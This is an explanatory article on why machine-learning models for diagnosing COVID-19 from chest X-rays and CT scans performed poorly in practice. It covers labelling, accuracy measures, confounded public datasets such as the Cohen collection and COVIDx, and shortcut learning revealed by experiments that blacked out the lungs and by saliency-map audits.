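# Dataset pitfalls in machine-learning diagnosis of COVID-19 from chest X-rays and CT scans

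## How a model learns to diagnose COVID-19 from images, and how its accuracy is measured

COVID-19 is the disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2. Some infected people have no noticeable symptoms, others get a fever and a cough, and some develop pneumonia. Doctors normally confirm an infection with RT-PCR, a laboratory test that detects the virus's genetic material, usually in a nose or throat swab. From early 2020, researchers also tried to detect the disease on chest X-rays, which are flat images, and on CT scans, in which a computer combines many X-ray images into a three-dimensional one. They used machine learning, giving a program example images labelled with the diagnosis and letting it adjust itself until its answers matched the labels. Hundreds of these models appeared, many with reported accuracy above 90%, but systematic reviews judged almost all of them unfit for clinical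 use. Much of the problem was in the images and in how they had been labelled as showing COVID-19 or not.

Early in the pandemic, diagnosis from images was attractive because swab tests were scarce and slow. Wuhan, the Chinese city at the centre of the first outbreak, could at first handle only 200 samples a day, according to China Daily's *Officials* (2020). In Sixth Tone's *In Wuhan, a COVID-19 Tester's Search for Answers*, a laboratory specialist who arrived there on 24 January 2020 describes a hospital with more than 80 inpatients, a quota of 20 tests a day and a wait of about five days for results. CT was faster, and in mid-February the surrounding province of Hubei began counting suspected patients with pneumonia on CT as confirmed cases, according to Xinhua's *China's Hubei reports jump in new cases of COVID-19* (2020). By early June, Wuhan could process a million samples a day. That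 month, WHO's *Use of chest imaging in COVID-19* (2020) advised against imaging for diagnosis wherever RT-PCR gave timely results. It still suggested imaging where the test was unavailable or results were late, and for patients whom doctors strongly suspected of having COVID-19 despite a negative swab. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020), a review updated until 2022, dropped diagnostic models from its last update because testing had become so widely available.

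### What the disease looks like on an image, when it shows at all

Healthy lung is mostly air and looks dark on an X-ray or CT scan. Pneumonia makes patches of it paler. A hazy patch, called a ground-glass opacity, leaves the blood vessels visible on CT but blurs their edges on an X-ray. A denser patch that hides the vessels and the airway walls is called a consolidation. COVID-19 pneumonia typically produces ground-glass patches in both lungs, towards the outer edge and the bottom. In *Chest X-Ray Findings in COVID-19 Patients Presenting to Primary Care*, Abougazia, Alnuaimi and colleagues (2021) found ground-glass patches in 93% of 417 abnormal X-rays from infected patients in Qatar, changes in the lower lung in 87% and changes in both lungs in 74%.

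Other diseases can look like COVID-19 on chest images. In March 2020 a group of American radiologists proposed standard wording for CT reports in the *Radiological Society of North America Expert Consensus Document* (Simpson, Kay and colleagues, 2020), with four categories: typical of COVID-19, indeterminate, atypical, and negative for pneumonia. The typical pattern can also come from influenza, or from organizing pneumonia, a reaction of the lung to injury that some drugs and connective-tissue diseases cause. Simpson and colleagues warn that radiologists sometimes cannot distinguish either from COVID-19 on CT.

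The bigger problem for a diagnostic program is that many infected people have normal images. According to Simpson and colleagues, just over half of patients had a normal CT scan in the first two days of symptoms. Across the seven studies pooled in Cochrane's *How accurate is chest imaging for diagnosing COVID-19?*, CT detected 56% of infections in people with no symptoms (confidence interval 35% to 74%).

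For X-rays the share depends enormously on who the patients are. The Qatari study took in everyone at the country's public primary care clinics who had a positive swab and an X-ray within 72 hours of it, during one month at the peak of the first wave. That made 2,485 people, about half of them between 18 and 39 years old, and only 16.8% had an abnormal X-ray. In *Chest X-ray findings in a large cohort of 1117 patients*, from four centres in the Italian region of Lombardy, the mean age was 63 and about four in five had an abnormal X-ray when they arrived. Inui, Gonoi and colleagues (2021), in *The role of chest imaging in the diagnosis, management, and monitoring*, cite two further groups. Among 1,964 patients with mild symptoms or none, 2% had an abnormal X-ray. Among 240 patients with mild symptoms, the figure was 63% in the first days of illness and 84% after the ninth day. (The gap between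 2% and 63% gives some idea of how little the word "mild" pins down.)

X-rays of COVID-19 patients therefore vary with where and when they were taken. Images labeled COVID-19 will mostly show visibly diseased lungs if they come from a hospital during a surge, and mostly clear lungs if they come from walk-in clinics.

### Building the classifier

One example is CAD4COVID-XRay, a program from the Dutch company Delft Imaging. Murphy, Muhairwe and colleagues (2023) describe its development and test it on another continent in *COVID-19 screening in low resource settings using artificial intelligence for chest radiographs*. Its developers collected chest X-rays from patients who came to a Dutch emergency department with respiratory symptoms in March and April 2020. They gave each image a label, the diagnosis the model has to reproduce, based on the patient's RT-PCR result.

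The next step was to train a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with a very large number of adjustable values, or weights. The network takes in the brightness of each pixel and produces a score. The training procedure compares the score with the label, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, makes those changes, and moves on to the next images, usually going through the whole collection many times. A few hundred or a few thousand images are too few to set so many weights from scratch, so developers usually start from a network already trained on another task. CAD4COVID-XRay was first trained on chest X-rays from before the pandemic. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020), a review of 61 papers, found that many of the CT models of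 2020 were first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. Training reinforces any pattern in the pixels that goes along with the label, and nobody tells the network what pneumonia is.

CAD4COVID-XRay outputs a score from 0 to 100, but a doctor needs a yes or a no, so someone has to choose the operating threshold, the score above which the result counts as positive. Developers should choose it using images set aside for tuning, before they look at the test images. Roberts and colleagues found that papers routinely reported test results without giving the threshold; only one paper gave it (0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1). Readers of the other papers cannot tell whether the developers chose the threshold beforehand or tried several and kept the one that gave the best test results.

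Finally, the model is tested on images that were not used in training. CAD4COVID-XRay was tested on X-rays of patients from a second Dutch hospital and did about as well as six radiologists.

### Where the labels come from

In the review by Roberts and colleagues, 32 papers used private hospital data, and 23 of these took their labels from RT-PCR or antibody tests. In a few others, the labels came from a reader who looked at each image and decided whether it showed COVID-19.

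The swab shows whether a person carries the virus, while the reader judges whether the image looks like COVID-19 pneumonia. These two labels often disagreed in Murphy and colleagues' data from clinics and hospitals in Lesotho and South Africa. A chest radiologist was given the X-rays of every participant with a positive RT-PCR and of an equal number with a negative one, matched by age and sex, without being told which were which. Of the 315 X-rays the radiologist could read, 153 came from people who were infected according to RT-PCR. The radiologist marked 24 of the 315 as consistent with COVID-19 pneumonia, and 18 of those 24 came from infected people. Of the 153 infected people, 100 had a completely normal X-ray.

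Training on these images with RT-PCR labels pushes the network to give high scores to 100 X-rays that look normal and may show no trace of the disease. The model either fails on them or gets them right for reasons unrelated to the lungs. If the developer uses the radiologist's labels instead, the same 100 X-rays count as correct negatives, so the reported accuracy rises even though the model misses 100 infected people. A model trained on these labels can at best reproduce the radiologist's readings, mistakes included, and its accuracy measures how often it agrees with the radiologist. That may be acceptable for a program meant to find pneumonia, but not when a paper claims that the model detects infection.

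Researchers make the same choice again when they score a model or a test. Whatever they treat as the truth is called the reference standard, and it can be wrong, since swabs also miss some infections. Cochrane's reviewers left out every study that used imaging as part of its reference standard, because such a study partly checks the scan against itself.

### The measures

Cochrane pooled 69 studies of chest CT in people with suspected COVID-19, about half of whom had it. CT was positive in 87% of the infected and negative in 78% of the rest. At those rates, in a group of 1,000 such people, 500 of them infected, CT would miss 65 infections and give 110 false positives.

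| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CT positive | 435 (true positives) | 110 (false positives) | 545 |
| CT negative | 65 (false negatives) | 390 (true negatives) | 455 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of infected people whom the test calls positive, 435 out of 500, or 87%. Specificity is the share of uninfected people whom it calls negative, 390 out of 500, or 78%. Both run down a column of the table, so neither changes just because the group contains more or fewer infected people. (They do change when the patients are sicker or healthier, as the X-ray figures from Qatar and Lombardy make plain. In Cochrane's individual CT studies sensitivity ran from 45% to 100% and specificity from 10% to 99%, and about half the studies had a high or unclear risk of bias, so the pooled values are rough.)

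A doctor with a positive scan in hand needs to read along the row. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, 435 out of 545, or 80%. Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct, 390 out of 455, or 86%. Both depend on prevalence, the share of the tested group that has the disease, which is 50% here:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

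If only 5% of people are infected, the formula gives 17% for the same CT scanner and readers. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 82.5% in the table and also changes with the mix of patients. In a group where 5% are infected, a program that calls everybody healthy is 95% accurate. A reported accuracy above 90% therefore means very little unless the reader knows who was in the test set.

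Raising the threshold for a positive result lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. In Murphy and colleagues' study, the radiologist graded X-rays on a scale that included a grade for pneumonia unlikely to be COVID-19 and a higher one for pneumonia consistent with it. If both grades count as positive, the radiologist caught 46 of the 153 infected people (30%) and correctly cleared 119 of the 162 others (73%). If only the higher grade counts, the same readings give 18 of 153 (12%) and 156 of 162 (96%).

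To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers calculate sensitivity and specificity at every possible threshold and plot them against each other. The area under that curve, the AUC, equals the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (Wynants and colleagues call it the C index, which is the same number for a yes-or-no diagnosis.) For the radiologist's ratings, there are 153 × 162 = 24,786 ways to pair an infected person with an uninfected one. The infected person has the higher rating in 6,140 pairs and the same rating in 13,877, which makes an AUC of about 0.53. CAD4COVID-XRay reached 0.60 on the same set of X-rays. It also reached 0.60 on all 3,231 X-rays in the study, only 5% of which came from infected people. This is expected, because the AUC doesn't depend on prevalence.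 The AUC also doesn't measure how well a particular threshold works, so a model can rank patients well and still give poor answers in a clinic whose patients all score somewhat higher or lower than the ones its developers had in mind.

### Where the test images come from

Internal validation tests a model on held-out images from the same source as its training images, and external validation tests it on images from a different source. Wynants and colleagues rank external validation as stronger evidence than internal validation, and "apparent" validation, which tests the model on the data used to develop it, as the weakest.

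CAD4COVID-XRay's test at the second Dutch hospital was external but still in the same country, and it did not predict the AUC of 0.60 in Lesotho and South Africa. The low AUC seems to be mostly due to the patients, since most of the infected people there had mild symptoms and clear lungs, and the radiologist did no better than the program. Passing an external validation is good evidence of how a program will perform on similar patients, but it may be worth very little for others.

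External testing also guards against shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease, such as a hospital's text marker in the corner of an X-ray. A model could learn a shortcut from the scans in one study that Simpson and colleagues describe. Radiologists in the study had to tell COVID-19 from other viral pneumonias on CT, and they were right between 60% and 83% of the time. All the COVID-19 scans came from China, and most of the others came from a single American institution. If a neural network were trained on these scans, any consistent difference between the two countries' scanners or image settings would separate the classes, perhaps better than the appearance of the lungs would. Held-out scans from the same collection have the same difference, so a model that relied on it would score very well in internal validation.

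Scans from a third place, with infected and uninfected patients from the same hospital, would probably expose the shortcut. Some shortcuts would still work there, however. Practically every hospital uses portable machines to X-ray patients at the bedside when they are too unstable to move. A model that has learned to recognise portable X-rays will therefore keep finding the sickest patients wherever its developers test it.

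## The public X-ray collections of 2020 and how they were merged

Training a COVID-19 classifier requires X-rays of people with and without the disease. In early 2020, X-rays without it were easy to find. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had put 108,948 chest X-rays online before the pandemic, and Stanford's hospital had added another 224,316. X-rays with COVID-19 were in the archives of the hospitals treating the patients, and an outside researcher needed approval from each hospital's ethics board. International data sharing didn't help either. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in respiratory pandemics*, WHO began collecting case data on 21 January with a form that had one checkbox for chest X-ray findings, and it dropped its radiology questions at the end of February.

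Most developers took their COVID-19 images from the open web and their images of healthy lungs from elsewhere, so a network could learn to tell the two groups apart by source.

### The Cohen collection

Most of them used a collection that appeared on GitHub in mid-February 2020. Joseph Paul Cohen, a researcher at the Montreal AI institute Mila, built it with a few colleagues. Cohen, Morrison and Dao (2020), in *COVID-19 Image Data Collection*, counted 123 frontal X-rays on 25 March, about 100 of them from patients with COVID-19. Some came from websites where doctors share cases, such as Radiopaedia, Figure 1 and the site of the Italian radiology society. Others were figures in journal articles, which the team extracted from the PDFs with a program called pdfimages. Using pictures that were already public avoided any breach of patient confidentiality.

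By September the collection had grown to 679 frontal X-rays from 412 people in 26 countries, as Cohen, Morrison and colleagues (2020) report in a second paper, also called *COVID-19 Image Data Collection*. Of these people, 281 were labeled as having COVID-19. Most of the others had another type of pneumonia, and very few had healthy lungs. In August Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues (2020), in *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets*, counted about 20 images with no finding among 650.

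The curators got the labels by reading the clinical notes that came with each image. Their file labels 281 patients as having COVID-19 and records a positive RT-PCR for 182. For western Europe, the figures are 49 and 5. A missing test result doesn't mean the diagnosis was wrong, since a doctor writing up a teaching case may leave it out, but nobody who downloads the file can check. Roberts and colleagues write that anybody can contribute an image to a public collection, so a developer cannot know whether the patients really had COVID-19.

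Cohen and colleagues warn that people probably published the images in their collection because they were clear examples or interesting cases, and that the collection doesn't represent the real distribution of patients. Of the 133 people whose intensive-care status the file records, 83 went to intensive care, and of the 119 whose survival it records, 25 died. Both shares are probably too high for the whole collection, because case notes are more likely to mention intensive care than its absence. In the Qatari clinics, by contrast, five in six infected people had a normal X-ray. The Cohen collection contains very few such patients for a network to train on.

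The collection also contains shortcuts of its own. COVID-19 was present in 50 of its 54 patients from eastern Asia but only 1 of its 42 from Australia and New Zealand, so a network that recognised an Australian source could rule out the disease without using any information from the lungs. The patient's position is also related to the diagnosis. COVID-19 accounts for 136 of the 161 X-rays of patients lying on their backs (84%), but 191 of the 326 taken from behind (59%), the usual view for patients who can stand. For this reason, the curators left the lying-down images out of most of their experiments.

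### From the hospital's archive to a JPEG

A hospital stores an X-ray as a DICOM file, which usually holds thousands of shades of grey and a header with details such as the machine, the view and the patient's age. Before the X-ray appears as a figure in an article, someone has usually shrunk it, reduced it to 256 shades and perhaps saved it as a JPEG, which discards fine detail to save space. The figure also lacks the header. Saving the image as a PNG, the other common format, preserves every pixel but cannot restore what an earlier step removed.

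*Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) lists problems that a group of researchers later found in the three popular sources they had used for an earlier model. Many images came from PDFs, at reduced resolution and with unknown processing, and had three colour channels, although X-rays have no colour. The researchers often couldn't tell where an image came from, and they didn't know how far the disease had progressed at the time of the X-ray.

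Shrinking and compressing an image can erase a faint ground-glass patch, making a diseased lung look clear. It can also leave traces such as blocky edges, and if only the COVID-19 images have been through a PDF, a network can learn to identify the disease by those traces. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control over the processing between the hospital and the PDF. They argue that the radiological finding must have survived, because otherwise the image would have been useless in the article. That seems right for the patch that the article was about, but it doesn't rule out traces that a human reader would hardly notice.

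### Healthy children as the comparison group

Many developers took their X-rays of healthy lungs from a set collected at the Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center in southern China. Kermany and colleagues released it in 2018 with a study of diagnosis by deep learning, and a copy with 5,863 images was available on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions and datasets. All the patients were between one and five years old. According to Labelbox's *chest x ray images*, a hosted copy of the set's description, the X-rays came from routine care. Unreadable scans were removed, two physicians graded each remaining image, and a third checked the images meant for evaluation. The set is reasonable for a program that detects pneumonia in small children.

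The Guangzhou X-rays are of children, so they are a poor comparison group for adults. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues point out that the youngest patient in the Cohen collection was 20 and the average age was 54. A developer who takes the COVID-19 images from Cohen and the healthy ones from Guangzhou therefore labels every adult as having COVID-19 and every child as healthy.

Some of the field's best-known papers combined images from different collections. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, describe one by Narin and colleagues, who combined 50 COVID-19 images from the Cohen collection with 50 healthy ones from the Guangzhou set on Kaggle and reported an accuracy of 98%. The Narin paper is the third most cited in the field, with 2,393 citations, according to *Mapping COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research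 in Medical Imaging*.

Suppose a network learns only to tell adults from children and nothing about the disease. The task is easy because a small child's chest has different proportions, and the network gets it right 98% of the time. Its developer tests it on 50 adults with COVID-19 and 50 healthy children. A clinic then uses it on 1,000 adults, 100 of whom are infected.

| | Developer's test | Adult clinic |
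| --- | --- | --- |
| Infected, called positive | 49 of 50 | 98 of 100 |
| Not infected, called positive | 1 of 50 | 882 of 900 |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 98% |
| Specificity | 98% | 2% |
| Positive predictive value | 98% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 98% | 11.6% |

The program keeps its sensitivity in the clinic because it labels nearly every adult positive. Its positive predictive value there equals the prevalence, so a positive result doesn't change the probability that a patient is infected. In a children's clinic, it would miss 98 of every 100 infected patients.

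The developer's own test cannot reveal this problem. Narin and colleagues used cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, but every part has the same split between adults and children. Adding the other 5,000 or so children from Guangzhou would only make the network better at recognising children. The 98% score alone doesn't show whether their network relied on age, because a network that did would have scored just as well.

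Correcting for age afterwards is nearly impossible. Researchers usually correct an unbalanced dataset by giving extra weight to the rare combinations, here healthy adults and infected children, but these data contain neither. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues write that normalising images across such separate age ranges "seems an impossible task".

### COVIDx and the Kaggle sets

Developers didn't have to combine collections themselves, because others released merged datasets under new names. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues traced the sources of the images in three of the main ones.

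| Merged dataset | Source of the COVID-19 images | Source of the other images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 radiography database (Kaggle) | Cohen collection, the Italian radiology society's site, 43 publications | Guangzhou children |
| V7 Darwin | Cohen collection | Guangzhou children |
| COVIDx | Cohen collection, the Kaggle radiography database, two smaller sets (Figure 1 and ActualMed) | RSNA pneumonia challenge |

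COVIDx became the most influential of the three. Wang, Lin and Wong (2020) built it to train a network called COVID-Net, and their paper, *COVID-Net*, has 3,605 citations, the most in the field. The dataset contains 13,975 X-rays, but only 358 of them, from 266 patients, show COVID-19. All 8,066 people without pneumonia came from the pneumonia challenge of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), as did most of the 5,538 with another pneumonia. The challenge organisers took their images from the NIH's collection, which predates the pandemic and so contains no COVID-19. COVIDx avoids the problem with children's X-rays, but a network can still get nearly every answer right by recognising the NIH's images.

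Merging also creates duplicates. An X-ray on the Italian society's site could end up in both the Cohen collection and the Kaggle radiography database, and COVIDx took COVID-19 images from both. Wang and colleagues removed images with the same source address, but this misses duplicates whose addresses differ between the two collections. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues found two suspicious entries in COVIDx, listed under different patient numbers. Both describe a 28-year-old man with a temperature of 39.1 °C, and their clinical notes are identical.

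Duplicates matter when one copy lands in the training set and the other in the test set, because the network can then classify the test image correctly by having memorized it. If a merged set contained every COVID-19 image twice under different names, and a random fifth of the files became the test set, about four out of five COVID-19 test images would have a copy in the training set. No one has shown that COVIDx has anywhere near this much duplication. But the early COVIDx test set that Maguolo and Nanni describe had only 31 COVID-19 images, so each memorized image could raise the measured sensitivity by about three percentage points.

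The group behind COVIDx later improved it. Pavlova, Terhljan and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-Net CXR-2*, assembled 19,203 X-rays, 5,210 of them from 2,815 infected patients. They kept patients in the test set out of the training set, cropped the top 8% of every image to remove printed text, and took the test images from patient groups that RSNA had curated. On 200 images from infected patients and 200 from others, the new network had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 97%. The larger number of patients and the better-documented test images are improvements. But the crop only removes text near the top edge, and if one RSNA group supplied the infected patients and another the uninfected ones, a network can score well on the test by recognising the group, as it could in training.

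Pavlova and colleagues also used software that highlights the parts of an image behind each decision, and two radiologists reviewed selected cases. They conclude that the network relies mainly on the lungs. However, differences in contrast or compression between sources affect the lungs as much as the corners, so a network that relies on the lungs could still be using those differences. Both COVID-Net papers state that the networks are not ready for production use.

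### X-rays with the lungs blacked out

Maguolo and Nanni tested how well a network could identify the source of a chest X-ray with most of the lungs hidden. They took images from the NIH and Stanford collections, the Guangzhou collection of children's X-rays, and the Cohen collection, which then had 144 frontal X-rays. They shrank each image until its shorter side was 360 pixels long and painted a black square of 300 by 300 pixels over the middle. On a square image, this covers 69% of the area and most of both lungs. They then trained AlexNet, a fairly simple network from 2012, on what was left.

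The AUC was between 0.928 and 0.999 for every pair of sources. The network assigned 93% to 94% of the NIH, Stanford and Guangzhou images to the right source. It did much worse on the Cohen collection, identifying only 88 of 144 images correctly and labeling 33 of the others as NIH images. Maguolo and Nanni's explanation is that doctors from all over the world uploaded the Cohen images, so they lack the common look that images from each of the other sources share.

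COVID-19 tends to appear near the outer edge of the lungs, and some of that edge may still be visible around the square. This can't explain the result, because the network also separated the NIH's images from Stanford's with an AUC of 0.999, and neither set contains any COVID-19.

In a second experiment, again with the middle of each image blacked out, Maguolo and Nanni trained AlexNet to separate the Cohen images from two of the other sources and then tested it on Cohen images and the source they had left out. The AUC fell to 0.68 when they left out the NIH, 0.62 for Stanford and 0.36 for Guangzhou. The last figure is worse than guessing. The network also labelled nearly every test image as a Cohen image, including those from the unfamiliar source. It had apparently learned what its two ordinary sources looked like and put everything else under COVID-19. If a full diagnostic model learned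 the same rule, a clinic with an unfamiliar X-ray machine would get a stream of false positives. (The next section describes a University of Washington experiment that tested full models on patients from other hospitals.)

Maguolo and Nanni want every paper that uses the Cohen collection to report how well a network can identify an image's source without the lungs. This test takes little work and is easy to interpret. If a model has an AUC of 0.95 on whole images and a network given images without the lungs gets 0.93, the model's result is no evidence that it has learned anything about COVID-19.

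### What 201 papers used

Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues (2021), in *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias*, searched for every public COVID-19 X-ray dataset and the papers that used them. They found 112 different datasets through Google's dataset search engine. Collecting the datasets referred to in papers published or posted between January 2020 and March 2021 produced 64.

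They then excluded every dataset that a developer couldn't properly check for bias. They removed sets without any real COVID-19 cases and sets of images with no further information or with only their origin. They also removed case collections such as Cohen's, because nobody had enrolled the patients under a common protocol, and merged sets, because these have all the problems of their sources and a model might also learn to recognise the source. Three of the 112 datasets from Google's search engine remained, as did nine of the 64 from the papers, including the same three.

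The nine surviving datasets ranged from 71 patients at a hospital in Hannover to nearly 8,000 people in the Valencia region of Spain. Six included a description of how patients were recruited, six included patients' ages, and three listed potential limitations. One of the nine, ActualMed, did not specify its patients' country or how they were diagnosed. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues conclude that almost none of the nine provides enough information to guarantee a model with a low risk of bias.

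Developers mostly used data from outside the nine datasets. Of 201 peer-reviewed papers that referred to a COVID-19 X-ray dataset, 68% cited the Cohen collection and about a third cited a merged set. Datasets from before the pandemic appeared in 60% of the papers, most often the Guangzhou X-rays of children, and private hospital data appeared in 17%. Of the nine, only ActualMed had more than two references.

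These percentages include every paper that refers to a dataset, even if its developers used the images only for preliminary training. The first references to the nine date from November 2020, by which time many of the papers must have been finished or under review. Developers had no better option for most of 2020, but that doesn't make their results any more reliable.

Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues also found papers in which the training and test data overlapped:

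- Gomes and colleagues trained on the Cohen collection and validated on the Hannover images. Cohen and colleagues had already added the Hannover images to their collection, so the test images were among the training images.
- Albahli and Albattah, and separately Ismael and Şengür, combined the Cohen collection with a Kaggle dataset called "bachrr" that contains the same cases.

Roberts and colleagues describe a third version of the mistake, in a paper that claimed external validation on a dataset that already included both training sets. The developers' only carelessness in these cases was probably to trust the datasets' names. Each merged dataset has its own title and web page, so developers have to trace its sources, sometimes through several steps, to find out that it shares patients with another. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues advise developers to go back to the original sources, do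 any merging themselves and list the images they used.

### Documentation since then

In *Revealing transparency gaps in publicly available COVID-19 datasets*, Alderman, Charalambides and colleagues (2024) examined 192 datasets that developers had used for medical AI during the pandemic. Of these, 48% recorded the patients' country of origin and 43% their age, while fewer than a quarter recorded sex, gender, race or ethnicity. Many lacked information on how the data were labelled, or on ethical review and consent. Many reused older data in ways that made the source hard to trace, and some contained unacknowledged old X-rays of children.

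The figure for age is especially worrying because developers could easily spot a comparison between adults and children if the dataset listed ages. Without ages, a developer would have to notice from the images that the healthy patients are toddlers, which a radiologist would see at once but a programmer might miss.

Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), some of whom had earlier worked on Roberts and colleagues' review, describe a tool for checking X-ray images in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*. They developed and tested it on X-rays from 39 centres in seven countries. The program standardises the images, crops them, removes printed text, and gives the developer statistics and a list of images to review by hand. In tests it removed all the text from 88.5% of images and part of it from 2.3%, and it failed entirely on 0.4%. The remaining 8.9% had no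 text to remove. It flagged only 34% of poor-quality images, mostly because it missed scratches and missing pixels.

Selby and colleagues also found that DICOM headers, which are lost in conversion to JPEG, can be unreliable. The header field that describes the image named the view in only 56.5% of files, and 2.9% of those descriptions would have mislabelled an X-ray taken from the side as a frontal one. Developers who have the original files therefore still need to check the images themselves.

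A tool like this can remove a hospital's text marker, but adding the healthy adults that a dataset lacks requires collecting images from infected and uninfected patients in the same hospitals. The location of those hospitals also matters. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty*, a paper on standards for biomedical datasets, cites a 2023 review of 110 MRI datasets that found none from low- and middle-income countries.

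### What the weak data are still good for

The curators of the Cohen collection never recommended using it the way most people did. They describe it as very biased and unbalanced, and warn against treating it as a typical benchmark. Their own test drew both classes from the collection and held out one continent at a time, to test models on patients from new places. They started from a network trained on 88,079 X-rays without COVID-19, and used its output to separate COVID-19 from other pneumonias in the first days of illness. The best AUC was 0.58, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. This estimate is rough because only 27 of the 155 cases were other pneumonias, but it is far below the 98% that came from adding healthy children.

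The same collection worked better for predicting severity, a task that doesn't depend on where the healthy patients come from. Radiologists had scored 94 of the images for how much of the lungs the disease affected, and the model's predictions correlated with those scores at about 0.8, again with continents held out. Cohen and colleagues had argued for uses like this, in which a program tracks the severity of a known illness.

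Badly documented X-rays can also help in pre-training, a preliminary round of training on another task. A network can learn a good deal from them by learning to recognise ribs, hearts and hazy patches, and later training and testing can use a smaller, cleaner set. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues think that datasets "close to useless" for training a diagnostic tool may be perfectly appropriate for pre-training. Developers must keep the pre-training patients out of the test set, and should test on well-documented patients from outside sources.

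Researchers are still training models on the Cohen collection in 2026, some more carefully. The pilot study *Toward Multi-Modal Deep Learning for Pulmonary Disease Classification* (2026) uses 668 of its X-rays, 478 with COVID-19 and 190 with other pneumonias. The researchers keep all images of a patient on the same side of the split between training and test data, and they state that the set is small and comes from case reports. They also take both classes from the one collection, which removes the children and the NIH's images but leaves no healthy lungs. The imbalance between countries remains, and a random split by patient puts X-rays from the same Australian source into both the training and test data.

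## An experiment at the University of Washington on what the models had learned

Maguolo and Nanni had used black squares to hide most of the lungs in chest X-rays and shown that a network could still recognise the images' source. But a diagnostic model is given the whole image and might still rely on the lungs. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks using the methods of several much-cited papers, tested them on patients from other hospitals, and then examined which parts of the images the networks used. DeGrave's doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), reprints the study with its supplementary results.

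### Two datasets, each tested on the other

The Cohen–NIH dataset was put together in the same way as the training data for models such as COVID-Net. Its COVID-19 images came from the Cohen collection and nearly all its other images from the NIH's archive, which comes from a single American hospital. The Spanish dataset took its COVID-19 images from BIMCV-COVID-19+, a collection from several hospitals in the Valencian region, and its other images from PadChest, an older archive from one hospital in the same region.

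| | Cohen collection | NIH archive | BIMCV-COVID-19+ | PadChest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset | Cohen–NIH | Cohen–NIH | Spanish | Spanish |
| X-rays | 408 | 112,120 | 1,596 | 96,270 |
| Patients | 262 | 30,805 | 1,015 | 63,939 |
| Share of X-rays with COVID-19 | 76.5% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Mean age | 57 | 47 | 61 | 66 |
| Share of X-rays from women | 36% | 44% | 43% | 51% |
| Share taken from the front | 26% | 40% | 58% | 5% |

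In both datasets, knowing the source of an image is almost enough to know the diagnosis. The team calls this near worst-case confounding. In a news article from the university's Allen School of computer science, Janizek says this allows a system to "just learn to recognize datasets". The team expected the Spanish dataset to be safer because one research group had published both halves and the patients came from one region.

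For their main model, the researchers used DenseNet-121, a common network design, pretrained on ordinary photographs. They trained it five times on each dataset with different random splits, keeping all of a patient's images on the same side of each split. They then tested each network on held-out images from its own dataset and on images from the other one.

| Training images | AUC, same dataset | AUC, other dataset |
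| --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen–NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Spanish | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The team writes that the networks trained on the Cohen–NIH images lost half their performance on the Spanish images. Their score fell from 0.992 to 0.76. Guessing scores 0.5, so they kept 53% of their advantage over guessing. Out of 1,000 pairs of one infected and one uninfected patient, they would rank 992 correctly on their own dataset and 760 on the Spanish images, compared with 500 by guessing. The networks trained on the Spanish images did worse, keeping only about 40% of their advantage.

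### Other explanations for the drop

Earlier research had suggested that networks with very many weights are especially prone to learning shortcuts. The team therefore trained nine more models on each dataset. Some copied designs that other groups had made for COVID-19, including COVID-Net, and two were much simpler than DenseNet-121. All nine did worse on the other dataset. The best AUC there was 0.80, from a design that averages twenty networks and had scored 0.999 on its own dataset, while the two simple models never got above 0.70.

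The drop in external AUC could also have come from the labels. The Cohen images tend to show visible disease, while the BIMCV labels came from laboratory tests and include infected people with clear lungs. A network trained on one dataset might therefore have learned real signs of COVID-19 that didn't match the labels in the other. To test this, the team relabelled the BIMCV images, counting a patient as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of the disease, and trained the networks again. The AUC was 0.973 on the same dataset and 0.74 on the other. The external AUC had risen by 0.04, which is less than the spread between training runs and much less than expected if the labels had been the main problem.

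### Saliency maps

These checks leave shortcuts as the best explanation, but they don't identify any. For that the team began with saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how much it contributed to the network's output. Their method, Expected Gradients, compares the patient's X-ray, x, with a reference image, x′, of an uninfected patient from the training data. The program blends the two, going a fraction α of the way from x′ to x, and measures how strongly the network's output f responds to a tiny change in pixel i. It multiplies the response by the difference between the two images at that pixel, and averages over many reference images and many values of α:

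importance of pixel i = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

A pixel therefore matters if it differs from the reference images and the network responds to the difference.

Some of the maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the laterality marker, a letter that shows the left or right side of the body, and its style differed between the sources. In the Cohen images, the maps highlighted arrows drawn for a publication. They also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, where radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19. In one infected patient's image, the most strongly highlighted areas were the bottom corners.

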